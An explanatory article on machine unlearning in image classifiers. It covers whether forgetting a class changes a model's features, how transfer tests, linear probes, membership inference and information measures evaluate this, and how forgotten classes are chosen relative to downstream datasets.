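# Testing Unlearned Image Models on Other Datasets: Does Forgetting a Class Persist in the Features?

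## Unlearning a class from an image model, and what transfer means

Machine unlearning aims to remove the influence of chosen training data from a trained machine-learning model. An image classifier sorts pictures into named categories, or classes, and the data to remove is often an entire class. After unlearning, the classifier can stop naming a class but still represent pictures of it internally as a distinct group. One way to check is a transfer test, which runs the altered model on a different collection of pictures and compares the result with that of a model that never trained on the class. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (Kim, Cha and Kim, 2025) applies such tests to nine unlearning methods, and *Erase at the Core* (Lee, Kim and Kim, 2026) uses them to evaluate a new one.

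### The two parts of a classifier

One example is a ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained on ImageNet-1K, a dataset of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, several dozen of which are kinds of bird. The network has two parts. The feature extractor (also called the encoder or backbone) turns a picture x into a feature vector z, a list of 2,048 numbers. The classifier head, the last layer, turns z into 1,000 scores, one per class, and the highest-scoring class is the model's prediction. Lee and colleagues write the network as f(x) = g(h(x)), where h is the feature extractor and g is the head.

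The head computes the score for class k as w_k · z + b_k, a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. Because the head is so simple, it works only if pictures of one class already lie close together in feature space, apart from the others. Ordinary training tends to produce that arrangement. Photographs of robins, for example, end up near one another, and the head only has to draw boundaries between the groups.

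Someone could therefore stop the model from ever naming a bird by editing a few dozen constants, lowering b_k far enough for every bird class. The feature extractor would not change, so robins would still cluster together in feature space. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) warned early on, using handwritten digits, that a network that no longer returns a score for "9" may still contain information about nines and merely suppress it in the output. Lee and colleagues call this superficial forgetting. Nobody proposes editing constants as a serious unlearning method, but several serious methods also leave the features largely unchanged.

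### Two sets of images and three models

Suppose the owner of the ImageNet model wants it to forget birds. The forget set is then all the training images in the bird classes, and the retain set is all the other training images. Three models come into the comparison:

- The original model trained on everything, birds included.
- The unlearned model is the original after some unlearning method has altered its weights.
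- The retrained model started from scratch and trained on the retain set only.

Researchers use the retrained model as the reference for successful forgetting because it shows what the network would have been like without the bird photographs. It never predicts "robin" because it was never trained on that label, but it still assigns some other label to a picture of a robin. *CoUn* (Khalil, Setayesh and Li, 2025) starts from the observation that a retrained model classifies forgotten images by their resemblance to the retained ones.

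A bird-free model's feature extractor still produces meaningful features for bird images, because it has learned about eyes, fur, branches and water from the remaining classes and much of that carries over. Golatkar and colleagues give a similar example with faces, where anyone can guess that a deleted portrait showed two eyes without consulting the model. In their account, forgetting concerns only the information that nobody could have inferred from the retain set, so a bird-free model need not be totally blind to birds.

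### Why remove a class, and why not retrain

Papers on unlearning usually begin by citing laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Researchers take this right to cover the data's influence on trained models as well as the stored records. Removing a class corresponds most closely to one person's request in face recognition, where each class may be one person.

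Another reason for unlearning is to remove unwanted content, which is probably a better fit for class removal in general. In *DUCK*, Cotogni, Bonato and colleagues (2023) give the example of a social media platform that changes its rules and has to remove a type of content it once accepted, both from the platform and from its models' training data. In *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023) cite wrong labels, outdated examples and data with harmful biases as other reasons.

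They also argue that success means different things in these cases. To remove a bias, the owner wants the model never to give the old answers, so the error on the forget set should be as high as possible. For privacy, the error should only be as high as the retrained model's, because unusually poor performance on certain pictures can reveal that someone had them removed. The transfer test uses the privacy standard, so the unlearned model should match the retrained model, and doing worse than it is also a failure.

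Retraining a model without the unwanted class is a reliable way to remove it, but it is slow. When Kim and colleagues removed 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, retraining a ResNet-50 took 4,667 minutes, a little over three days, and the model's owner would have to repeat this for every new request. *Machine Unlearning via Null Space Calibration*, by Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), describes a faster exact method called SISA, which splits the training data into segments, trains a separate model on each, and retrains only the models whose segments contain the data to be deleted. They consider the computation it requires still substantial. SISA would probably save little time when removing a whole class, since a random split puts some of the class's images in every segment and every model would need retraining.

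Most research has therefore gone into approximate unlearning, which adjusts the original model's weights to try to get close to the retrained model. It lacks the guarantee that retraining gives, so it has to be tested.

### The nine methods

These are the methods that Kim and colleagues compared, described here for the bird example.

- Fine-tuning continues to train the original model on the retain set alone, so that its ability to recognise birds fades for lack of practice.
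- Gradient ascent runs training in reverse on the forget set, changing the weights so as to increase the error on bird images.
- Random labelling trains the original model on the bird images with wrong labels drawn at random.
- Pseudo-labelling (PL) also trains on relabelled bird images, but gives each one the retained class that the original model rates as likeliest.
- SalUn, from Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, changes only the weights to which the error on the forget set is most sensitive, and uses random labels to do it.
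- DUCK shifts the feature vector of each bird image towards the nearest centre of another class, while ordinary training on the retain set protects the other classes.
- Contrastive unlearning (CU), from Lee, Zhang and colleagues, in *Contrastive Unlearning*, pulls the feature vectors of bird images in among those of retained images, again with ordinary training on the retain set alongside.
- SCAR, from Bonato, Cotogni and Sabetta, in *Is Retain Set All You Need in Machine Unlearning?*, works like DUCK but takes account of the spread of each class as well as its centre, and keeps the model's outputs on other images close to the original's.
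- SCRUB, the method of Kurmanji and colleagues, trains a copy of the original model to match the original's outputs on the retain set and to depart from them on the forget set.

The first five methods act through the labels or the classification error. DUCK, CU and SCAR act directly on the feature vectors, so one might expect them to do better on a test of features. SCRUB compares outputs.

Running time depends mostly on whether a method needs the retain set. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, gradient ascent, random labelling, PL and SalUn ran without it and took 25 to 34 minutes. SCRUB, SCAR, CU and DUCK took 330 to 914 minutes, and fine-tuning took about 1,200. With 100 of 1,000 classes to forget, the retain set is about nine times the size of the forget set, so a method that trains on it must process far more images.

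Three of the methods that Kim and colleagues tested differ from the published originals, so their scores apply to these variants. Chen and colleagues combine pseudo-labelling with a restriction that limits weight updates to directions that leave the network's response to retained images almost unchanged. Kim and colleagues describe the pseudo-labelling but not the restriction. Fan and colleagues' objective for SalUn includes a term that preserves accuracy on the retain set, but Kim and colleagues list SalUn among the methods that do not use that set. Bonato and colleagues designed SCAR for owners who no longer have the retain set, and used unrelated outside images to preserve the model's behaviour. Kim and colleagues used retained classes instead.

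### Transfer learning

Training a network on a million photographs is expensive, so most people who need an image classifier start with a network that somebody else has trained. They remove the head and keep the feature extractor. This is called transfer learning, where features learned on one dataset are reused on another with different labels. Often the new user freezes the extractor, which means leaving its weights unchanged. They then pass each new picture through the extractor, store its feature vector, and fit a small classifier to these vectors, such as a new linear head or a rule that gives each picture the label of its nearest neighbours.

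A birdwatching society could use an ImageNet model's features to identify local species, given a few thousand labelled photographs of them. This can work even if the model was never trained on a class for those species, as long as its features place photographs of the same species close together. Training on several dozen other kinds of bird helps the model learn such features.

Researchers used transfer to measure feature quality well before they applied it to unlearning. Kim and colleagues cite its use in comparing network architectures and methods that learn without labels. Transfer matters in practice for unlearning because developers train large models on pictures gathered from the web and then reuse their feature extractors in many different applications. If the forgetting took place in the head, it is lost when the next user discards the head.

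How much this matters depends on why the owner wanted the class removed. If a company removes classes of explicit images and releases the model, but the features still separate those images cleanly, anyone with a few labelled examples can restore the removed ability by attaching a new head. Lee and colleagues make a similar argument in *Contrastive Unlearning* against the crude fix of replacing any prediction of the forgotten class with a random retained label. The patterns stay in the weights, and an adversary who obtains the model may recover them. The risk is lower for a company that keeps its model on its own servers and returns only class names.

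Reuse is also a reason not to forget too much. A user who wants to classify furniture doesn't need the model to recognize birds, but is worse off if unlearning birds damages the features for everything else.

### The question the test asks

A transfer test checks whether the unlearned model's features behave on new data like those of a model retrained without the forgotten classes. A(h, D) is the accuracy on a new labelled dataset D of a simple classifier that uses the frozen features of extractor h. The extractors of the original, unlearned and retrained models are h_o, h_u and h_r. If forgetting succeeded, A(h_u, D) should be close to A(h_r, D).

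Let D be a set of bird photographs. If removing the bird classes weakens the network's bird features, the retrained model's accuracy A(h_r, D) will be lower than the original's, A(h_o, D). An unlearned model that still scores near the original has probably kept bird features it should have lost. If it scores far below the retrained model, the method has damaged the features instead of removing birds from them. The owner hopes for a score near the retrained model's, but two extractors can reach the same accuracy with rather different features, so Kim and colleagues also compare the features themselves.

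The test fits into a more general definition from Golatkar and colleagues. They consider any "readout function", meaning any procedure that takes a model's weights w and tries to extract information about the forget set. Let S(w) be the weights after unlearning. In its simplest form, their condition for forgetting with respect to a readout r is

KL( P(r(S(w)) | all the data) ‖ P(r(w) | retain set only) ) = 0.

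P is the distribution of results over repeated training runs, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are identical. A divergence of zero means the readout has the same distribution of results whether the model trained on everything and then unlearned the forget set, or never had the forget set. Accuracy on a downstream dataset is one possible readout. Golatkar and colleagues prove that if the weights themselves have the same distribution in both cases, then so does every readout, but agreement on one readout does not guarantee agreement on the weights or on other readouts.

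### Whole classes, not single images

All of this concerns the removal of whole classes. Unlearning research also studies forget sets made up of individual images, where the model should still recognise the classes those images belong to. For example, a patient might withdraw one scan from a medical dataset, or a photographer might withdraw one picture of a robin.

A model retrained without any bird images gets every bird image wrong, but a model retrained without a random sample of images still gets most of the removed images right, because it has learned from many similar ones. Fan and colleagues removed a random tenth of the training images from CIFAR-10, a small dataset with ten classes, and retrained the model. It classified about 95 percent of the removed images correctly, almost the same as its accuracy on test images.

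The methods also have to change when a whole class is forgotten. To forget a single robin image, contrastive unlearning pushes its features away from those of the remaining robin images and pulls them towards those of other classes. If the whole robin class is forgotten, no robin images remain to push away from, so the method can only pull the features towards other classes.

The transfer test is too coarse to detect the removal of a single image. One ImageNet class has around 1,300 training images, and a hundred classes make up about a tenth of the dataset, enough to shift the features measurably. A single image is less than a millionth of the dataset. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that deleting one is unlikely to change the features by a statistically detectable amount, and that accuracy on the original task is no better for detecting the deletion. A membership inference attack, which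 tries to infer from a model's outputs whether a particular image was in its training set, is more suitable.

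## What tests on the original task measure and what they miss

Most researchers judge an unlearned model on its original task. Kim and colleagues list eight earlier papers on unlearning in image classifiers, none of which tested a model on a second dataset. Most removed a single class from a small dataset. Tests on the original task catch many failures, but a model can pass them even if its feature extractor is unchanged.

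### Accuracy on the forget and retain sets

Forget accuracy is the share of forget-set images that the unlearned model still names correctly, and retain accuracy is the same share for the retain set. Both sets consist of training images, so researchers usually repeat the measurements on held-out images, which show the same classes but which no model trained on. In the bird example, the held-out images show whether the model has stopped recognising robins in general or only the robin photographs it trained on.

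The target for each number is the retrained model's value. When Kim and colleagues removed 100 random classes from ImageNet-1K, their retrained ResNet-50 scored zero on both kinds of forget-class images, 76.0 percent on the retain set and 75.6 percent on held-out images of the retained classes. They combine the four comparisons into a score called AGL, for "average gap of logit-based metrics" (logits are the raw class scores that the head produces). Let Acc(θ, D) be the accuracy of model θ on the images D, as a fraction, and let G(D) = |Acc(θ_u, D) − Acc(θ_r, D)| be the gap between the unlearned model θ_u and the retrained model θ_r. Then

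AGL = (1 − G(D_f)) × (1 − G(D_r)) × (1 − G(D_f^test)) × (1 − G(D_r^test)),

where D_f and D_r are the forget and retain sets and the other two are their held-out counterparts. A perfect match gives 1. Despite the name, AGL is a product, so one bad term is enough to ruin it. By this formula the original model would get about 0.05.

The printed formula includes the held-out forget set twice and omits the held-out retain set. This must be a misprint, because the published scores can be reproduced only with the held-out retain set in the last term. For example, SCRUB's four gaps are 1.1, 8.7, 1.1 and 9.9 percentage points, and 0.989 × 0.913 × 0.989 × 0.901 = 0.80, which is the published score. The printed formula would give 0.88.

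DUCK did best on this measure, with 0.96, followed by pseudo-labelling (0.94), contrastive unlearning (0.92), SCAR (0.87), SCRUB (0.80) and fine-tuning (0.78). SalUn got 0.15, and gradient ascent and random labelling got 0.12 each. Those three forgot most of what they were meant to, with forget accuracies between 1.5 and 10.4 percent, but their retain accuracy fell to between 11 and 20 percent. Random labelling and SalUn had scored well on CIFAR-10, so success on a small dataset was a poor guide to success on a large one. AGL is useful for finding methods that badly damage the model.

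### Membership inference

A membership inference attack relies on the fact that models tend to be more confident about images they trained on. Kim and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a simple classifier, to tell retain-set images from unseen test images by the model's confidence. They then applied it to the forget set and measured the percentage of images it classified as unseen. The retrained model scored 100 percent. Pseudo-labelling, DUCK and SCRUB scored 99, and gradient ascent scored 98. Random labelling scored 8, and all the other methods scored at least 87.

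Gradient ascent's 98 percent is weak evidence of forgetting, since the same model misclassified almost nine in ten retained images. A model that badly damaged probably has low confidence on all images, which is enough to make the forget images look unseen. The attack also judges images one at a time, so it is a poor test of whether the model still represents the class as a group.

Stronger attacks find more evidence of imperfect unlearning in a model's outputs than the common tests do. *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram, 2025) used one called U-LiRA on CIFAR-10. The attacker must train several extra models, some unlearned and some retrained, and learns to tell their outputs apart. Against a perfect unlearning method, it would be right 50 percent of the time, no better than guessing. It was right 97.5 percent of the time against SalUn, 96.8 percent against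 random labelling and 71.9 percent against SCRUB.

### Passing the tests with the head alone

Even if an unlearned model's outputs matched a retrained model's perfectly, its features could still differ. The head computes its scores as Wz + b, where z is the feature vector. An ImageNet ResNet-50 has 2,048 features and only 1,000 scores, so z can move in at least 1,048 independent directions without changing any score. *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) uses this fact in a short proof. The proof adds a fixed nonzero vector z₀, with Wz₀ = 0, to a retrained model's features for every forget-set image. The outputs stay the same because W(z + z₀) = Wz, but the features of all the forget-set images have shifted by the same vector, and a new linear readout can detect the shift.

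That only proves such a model can exist. Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2026), in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning*, built a practical example using a method they call head distillation. They froze the original model's extractor, which left its features unchanged, and trained only the head to reproduce the original's outputs with the forgotten class's score set to minus infinity. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, this took 6.2 seconds, while the five published methods they compared it with took 30 to 60 times as long. The resulting model forgot the class completely and lost less than half a point of test accuracy relative to the retrained model. It also came closer to the retrained model than any of the five on membership inference, and second closest on the divergence between output distributions.

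*An Illusion of Unlearning?* (Gao, Unal and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect something similar from serious unlearning methods. The argument starts from neural collapse, a pattern that appears when training continues until the training error is almost zero. The feature vectors of each class k gather around their mean μ_k, measured from the centre of all the classes. The means are as far apart as possible, and the head's weight vector w_k points in the direction of μ_k. With K classes, the cosine of the angle between any two means is −1/(K − 1), which gives an angle of about 96 degrees for ten classes.

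Suppose someone now unlearns class k by gradient ascent and the class means stay where they are. Gao and colleagues prove that the resulting head weights satisfy

w_k = −(1 − γ) μ_k, and w_i ∝ α μ_i + β μ_k for each retained class i,

with α, β and γ between 0 and 1. The forgotten class's weight vector has turned round to point directly away from its own images. Its cosine with their features is −1, the lowest possible value, and every retained class has a higher one. If the prediction goes to the class with the highest cosine, it is never class k, and forget accuracy is zero. The retained classes' weights shift only a little, so retained images keep their labels. The proof assumes that the features don't move, so it shows that a method has no need to change them. Whether real methods change them anyway is something only experiments can settle.

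After unlearning one CIFAR-10 class, Gao and colleagues found that the head's weights for the retained classes still lined up with their class means, while the forgotten class's weights had moved away from theirs. They then reran the unlearning methods with everything frozen except the head. Random labelling, SalUn, SCRUB and NegGrad+ (gradient ascent combined with training on the retain set) reached zero forget accuracy either way, and each kept slightly more retain accuracy when only the head could change. Fine-tuning the whole network left the model still classifying 47.7 percent of the forgotten class correctly, but fine-tuning only the head reduced this to zero. Judged by outputs, the head-only version is therefore better, even though its features are the same as before unlearning.

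They also tested a variant that removes this shortcut by requiring each weight vector in the head to equal the mean feature vector of its class. The head's weights then cannot move away from the features of a class that still forms a cluster. On the same CIFAR-10 task, forget accuracy under random labelling rose from zero to 80.7 percent. It was 78.1 percent with SalUn, 54.5 percent with NegGrad+ and 33.8 percent with SCRUB. Most of the apparent forgetting under random labelling seems to have been in the head.

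Kim and colleagues made a similar comparison on ImageNet with 100 classes to forget. They ran each method once on all the layers and once on the last layer only, then compared the two resulting models by their difference in AGL and by centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 for how similar two models' features are on the same images. They report high similarity and a fairly small AGL difference, whereas reorganising the features in the full run should have produced low similarity and a large difference. They hypothesise that changing the head is the easiest way to satisfy an objective defined on outputs, so training does that without reorganising the extractor, which is harder.

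Gradient ascent, random labelling and SalUn were exceptions. They left features that resembled neither the original model's nor the retrained model's, which fits their collapse in retain accuracy. High similarity to the original is also weaker evidence than it seems, because even the retrained model's features have a similarity of 0.88 to the original's when 100 random classes are removed.

### Reading the features with the original labels

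A more direct check examines the features without the original head, still using the original images and class names. The simplest tool is a linear probe. The researcher freezes the extractor, trains a new linear head on all the training images, including the forgotten classes with their true labels, and measures how well it recognises those classes. The Knowledge Retention score, from *ESC: Erasing Space Concept for Knowledge Deletion* (2025), is one such measure. It tests for knowledge deletion, a stricter goal under which the features must not leak the forgotten knowledge either.

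Gao and colleagues removed between 1 and 20 classes from image models and then probed them. They used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and ResNet-50 on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The table gives some of the resulting accuracies on the forgotten classes, in percent.

| Model | CIFAR-10, 1 class: own head | CIFAR-10, 1 class: probe | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes: own head | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes: probe |
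|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 94.0 | 66.0 | 66.1 |
| Retrained | 0.0 | 77.4 | 0.0 | 30.4 |
| Random labelling | 0.0 | 92.5 | 1.0 | 57.8 |
| SalUn | 0.0 | 92.6 | 3.4 | 56.5 |
| SCRUB | 0.0 | 74.8 | 5.5 | 56.9 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.0 | 67.1 | 0.0 | 54.7 |

With one CIFAR-10 class removed, random labelling and SalUn keep almost the original model's features, but SCRUB and NegGrad+ score slightly below the retrained model. The results are worse on Tiny-ImageNet. Retraining without 20 classes lowers the probe's accuracy by about 36 points, but none of these four methods lowers it by more than 12. Gao and colleagues also tracked random labelling on CIFAR-10 as it ran. The model stopped predicting the forgotten class within the first few iterations, while the probe's accuracy barely changed throughout.

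Yong and colleagues ran the same kind of probe on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. Its accuracy on the forgotten class was 98.2 percent for the original model and 45.1 percent for the retrained one. Four unlearned models had an output accuracy of zero or nearly zero on that class, but the probe's accuracy was 83.4 percent for POUR-P, 74.7 percent for Amnesiac, and 70.2 percent for both SSD and POUR-D. POUR-P had the highest probe accuracy of the four, even though both POUR methods are meant to act on the features.

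A low probe score doesn't always mean successful forgetting. UNSIR, which damages the network with specially built noise and then repairs it on retained images, scored 54.2 percent, not far above the retrained model. But its probe accuracy on the retained classes was only 23.9 percent, compared with 98.3 percent for the retrained model, so UNSIR had badly damaged the features for those classes too.

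Yong and colleagues also tested whether what remained of a forgotten class made it easier to relearn. They fine-tuned models on five forget-set images and counted the epochs until held-out accuracy on the class reached 90 percent. Seven of ten retrained models reached it, in 44 to 48 epochs. SSD took 25 to 35 epochs in all three runs, and POUR-D took 15 or 16 in the two runs where it succeeded. Both kept far more accuracy on the other classes than the retrained models did. Probe scores did not predict recovery in every case. Amnesiac scored 74.7 percent on the probe but never recovered the class. SCRUB recovered it in four or five epochs, but by then its accuracy on all the other classes had fallen to zero.

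### The Information Difference Index

A linear probe reads only the last layer of the extractor, and only what a linear classifier can use. The Information Difference Index (IDI) of Jeon and colleagues covers several layers and allows for more complicated patterns. Let Y be 1 if an image belongs to the forget set and 0 if it doesn't, and let Z_ℓ be the features at layer ℓ. The mutual information I(Z_ℓ; Y) measures how much knowing the features reduces the uncertainty about Y. With superscripts u, r and o for the unlearned, retrained and original models,

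IDI = Σ_ℓ [I(Z_ℓ^u; Y) − I(Z_ℓ^r; Y)] / Σ_ℓ [I(Z_ℓ^o; Y) − I(Z_ℓ^r; Y)].

The numerator is the extra information left in the unlearned model, and the denominator is the information that real removal takes away. A model that matches the retrained one gets 0 and the original gets 1. A negative value means the method removed more than retraining would have, which Jeon and colleagues call over-unlearning. If real removal hardly changes the features, the denominator is close to zero and the index becomes unstable.

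Jeon and colleagues estimate mutual information because it can't be calculated exactly for features like these. For each layer, they freeze the network up to that point, reset the later layers to random values, and train them to distinguish forget-set from retain-set images. The training objective gives a lower bound on the mutual information. In practice, they use only the later blocks because the original and retrained models hardly differ in the early ones.

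Head distillation scored an IDI of 1, as it should. On CIFAR-10 with one class removed, SalUn scored 0.94, random labelling 0.83, fine-tuning 0.67, gradient ascent 0.33 and SCRUB −0.06. The order was quite different on ImageNet with five classes removed, where random labelling scored 1.00, SCRUB 0.52, SalUn 0.34, gradient ascent 0.33 and fine-tuning 0.10.

SCRUB is the clearest example of how much the dataset matters. All three groups found it close to the retrained model on CIFAR-10, two of them by probe and Jeon and colleagues by IDI. It was much further from the retrained model on Tiny-ImageNet in Gao and colleagues' probe and on ImageNet by IDI. Even on CIFAR-10, the match was partial. Yong and colleagues retrained ten models with different random seeds and compared their features on the forget set. The CKA between retrained models was roughly 0.78 to 0.84, while the CKA between SCRUB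 and the retrained models averaged 0.52.

### Why the retrained model is not at zero

A probe can recognise a class that was left out of the retrained model's training data because the probe itself trains on labelled images of that class. The features only need to separate those images somewhat from the others, and features learned from other classes do this well enough, as with the bird-free model.

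The retrained model scores above zero, by an amount that depends heavily on the set-up. Three groups removed one CIFAR-10 class from a ResNet-18, where guessing among the ten classes would be right 10 percent of the time. Gao and colleagues' probe scored 77.4 percent on the retrained model, and Yong and colleagues' scored 45.1 percent. Jeon and colleagues trained new heads on 2 percent of the data and got no more than 41 percent from the retrained model, against over 82 percent from models unlearned with random labelling and SalUn. Because the groups trained their probes differently, comparing scores across papers is not very informative. The useful comparison is between an unlearned model and a retrained model measured in the same way.

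*Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses the forgetting gap as its main measure. This is the probe's accuracy on the unlearned model minus its accuracy on the retrained model. The paper studies vertical federated learning, in which several parties each hold part of every input and share features with one another. Its probe only has to tell the forgotten class from the rest. On the six datasets for which the paper reports gaps, the probe was right 54 to 83 percent of the time on retrained models. On chest X-rays, a method called boundary unlearning reduced output accuracy on the forgotten class to zero, but the probe was still right 94.7 percent of the time, about 15 points more than on the retrained model. Another method appeared to succeed on the same data, with a gap of −9.4 points, but its accuracy on the retained classes was only 34.3 percent, compared with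 92.8 percent for the retrained model.

Gao and colleagues prefer the lowest probe accuracy they can get, rather than a match with the retrained model. With the head tied to the class means, UNSIR lowered probe accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 31.2 percent, compared with the retrained model's 77.4, while retain accuracy fell by about three points. Such a low probe accuracy suits an owner who wants harmful content gone, but it doesn't meet the privacy standard of matching the retrained model.

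### Where the forgotten images go

Khalil and colleagues observed that retrained models tend to assign images of the forgotten class to similar classes, and this tendency can be strong. When Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues retrained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without the automobile class, the model classified most automobiles as trucks. In a two-dimensional map of its features, automobiles and trucks formed one cluster, whereas the original model separated them. This also helps explain why a probe does worse on a retrained model than on the original, since the probe has to separate automobiles from trucks using features that were never trained to distinguish them.

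Forget accuracy misses this because it counts all wrong answers alike. A model that calls every automobile a truck and one that calls every automobile a frog both score zero. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues therefore designed a class membership inference attack. They fit a simple classifier that uses the model's "truck" score to tell trucks from the other retained classes, then measure the percentage of automobiles it labels as trucks. In models retrained without automobiles, the figure was 90.1 percent. It was 76.7 after fine-tuning, 56.1 with SCAR, 35.2 with random labelling, 9.7 with SCRUB and 6.5 with SalUn. Most of the unlearned models no longer recognised automobiles, but the truck scores they gave them still differed from those of a retrained model.

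The same paper proposes a remedy that acts only on the model's outputs. For each forget-set image, it takes the original model's probabilities p(y|x), drops the forgotten class, multiplies each remaining probability by exp(βs_y), where s_y is the similarity of class y to the forgotten one, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Training towards these targets raised the automobile figure to 83.6 percent. Looking at which wrong answers the model gives can therefore reveal some of what accuracy misses.

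### How a downstream test differs

All of these tests use images of the forgotten classes. A downstream test uses another dataset with its own labels, so the evaluator can run it after deleting the forget set if a retrained model is available for comparison. Kim and colleagues say their evaluation has an advantage over the IDI and the Knowledge Retention score because it needs no further training or label supervision. That is true of their CKA comparison, but measuring k-NN accuracy requires the downstream labels, because k-NN assigns each image the majority label of its nearest neighbours.

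| | Output tests on the original task | Feature tests with the original labels | Downstream test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Forget and retain accuracy, AGL, membership inference | Linear probe, Knowledge Retention score, IDI | k-NN accuracy and CKA on Office-Home |
| Labels | Original classes | Original classes, or forgotten versus retained | The new dataset's classes |
| Images | Training images and held-out images of the same classes | Training images and held-out images of the same classes | A different collection |
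| Readout | The model's own head | A new classifier or information estimator trained on the features | A simple classifier on frozen features, or a direct comparison of features |
| Forget-set images needed | Yes | Yes | No |
| Success | Outputs like the retrained model's | Forgotten classes no easier to recover than from the retrained model | Accuracy and features like the retrained model's |
| What can go undetected | Forgotten classes that remain separate in the features | Changes in how the features work on other images and tasks | Leftovers of classes unlike anything in the new dataset |

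## Choosing the forgotten classes and the downstream dataset

A downstream test is only useful if the forgotten classes are relevant to the downstream dataset. If a model forgets birds and is then tested on furniture, almost any result is uninformative, because recognising furniture hardly depends on having seen birds. Kim and colleagues removed several groups of ImageNet classes and tested the resulting models on three datasets. On two, they found groups whose removal made a large difference. On the third, even removing 300 well-matched classes made only a modest difference.

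### The removal effect

The original and retrained models are enough to measure the fit. The removal effect is the difference between their accuracies on the downstream dataset D:

R = A(h_o, D) − A(h_r, D).

R is the accuracy a network loses on D by never having trained on the forget set, and it determines how sensitive the test is. If R is 2 points, a model that has unlearned nothing scores 2 points above the retrained model, and a perfectly unlearned model matches it. If the unlearning method's results vary by 1.5 points from run to run, one score can't show which case applies. With an R of 20 points, the same variation hardly matters. The Information Difference Index of Jeon and colleagues has the same weakness.

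If the removal effect is small, the evaluator cannot detect leftover knowledge of the forgotten classes but can still detect damage. A method that badly damages the feature extractor will score far below the retrained model on almost any dataset.

R also can't be much larger than the original model's accuracy, so the original has to transfer well. Many unlearning papers use networks trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, whose images are only 32 pixels wide. Such a network probably distinguishes 200 bird species too poorly for its accuracy to fall much, so an ImageNet model is a better starting point.

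### The three datasets

Office-Home has about 15,500 images of everyday objects in 65 classes. It was built for research on domain adaptation, which studies how models cope when the style of the images changes, so each class appears in four styles called Art, Clipart, Product and Real World. Many of its classes, such as backpack, hammer, mop and screwdriver, have a direct counterpart in ImageNet. Others, such as scissors, fork and paper clip, don't, although ImageNet has similar tools and kitchen utensils.

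ImageNet consists mostly of photographs, and features learned from it suit some Office-Home styles better than others. In *Rethinking the Role of Pre-Trained Networks in Source-Free Domain Adaptation*, Zhang, Shen and Foo (2022) fitted a simple classifier to the features of an ImageNet ResNet-50 for each style, using all of that style's labelled images. Accuracy was 86.0 percent on Real World, 81.2 on Art and 65.5 on Clipart.

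CUB-200-2011 (CUB) has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, about 59 per species. ImageNet also covers birds well, but in much less detail, with 59 classes. A few classes, such as the indigo bunting, are the same in both datasets. More often, one ImageNet class covers several CUB species, as the albatross class does for three. The task is hard because many species differ only in small markings. The original ResNet-50 classifies 43.4 percent of CUB images correctly, compared with 80.3 percent on Office-Home.

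DomainNet-126 is a subset of DomainNet that keeps 126 of its 345 classes and four of its six styles (Clipart, Painting, Real and Sketch). The classes include animals, plants, vehicles and household objects. Most have a similar class in ImageNet, but DomainNet's labels are usually much broader. For example, DomainNet has one class for dogs, while ImageNet has more than a hundred for different breeds.

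The test depends on how much accuracy a network loses when the related ImageNet classes are missing from its training. Kim and colleagues don't count how many classes each dataset shares with ImageNet, but a count of matching names would be a poor guide to this loss, because a class can supply useful features without having the same name.

### Why random classes make a weak test

Most unlearning experiments choose the classes to forget at random. Kim and colleagues call this random-N forgetting, where N is the number of classes forgotten. It is a weak test on ImageNet because many classes resemble one another. A random draw of 100 classes includes about six of the 59 bird classes, and a network can still learn about beaks, wings and plumage from the remaining 53 or so.

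A random draw is unlikely to clear out even a small group of similar classes. If five classes closely resemble one another, the chance that a draw of 100 from 1,000 includes all five is

(100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) / (1000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996) ≈ 0.000009,

or about 1 in 110,000. In nearly every draw, at least one of the five stays in the retain set and supplies much the same features as the missing ones. Kim and colleagues offer this as the likely reason why their original and retrained models had such similar features after the removal of 100 random classes.

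The same problem arises outside unlearning. In *A Data-Based Perspective on Transfer Learning*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) studied which ImageNet classes help or hurt performance on other datasets. They rejected the obvious experiment of leaving out one class at a time and retraining, because they expected that removing a single dog breed would have almost no effect when a hundred others remained, even though removing all the dogs at once might change the features considerably.

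### Selecting the top N classes

Kim and colleagues propose top-N forgetting, a four-step procedure that removes the N ImageNet classes most similar to the downstream dataset's classes.

1. Pass the images of both datasets through the original model's feature extractor.
2. Average the feature vectors within each class. ImageNet yields 1,000 mean vectors, and Office-Home yields 65.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between each ImageNet mean u and each downstream mean v, which is u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖). It equals 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.
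4. Rank the ImageNet classes by similarity and take the top N as the forget set.

Each ImageNet class has 65 similarities, one for each Office-Home class, which must be reduced to a single number for the ranking. Kim and colleagues don't give an exact rule for this. For the Office-Home top-100 list, they describe taking the ImageNet classes most similar to the 65 Office-Home classes and then adding the next 35. That suggests ranking each ImageNet class by its highest similarity, as the following example does.

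Suppose the extractor produces three numbers per image, and the downstream dataset has two classes, mug and backpack, with means (4, 1, 0) and (0, 4, 1). The original model has five classes. One of them is backpack, which has two training images with features (1, 5, 0) and (1, 3, 2), so its mean is (1, 4, 1). The similarity between this mean and the downstream backpack mean is (0 + 16 + 1) / (√18 × √17) = 0.97. The table gives the other similarities.

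| Original class | Mean features | Similarity to mug | Similarity to backpack | Best match | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee mug | (5, 1, 1) | 0.98 | 0.23 | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| Backpack | (1, 4, 1) | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
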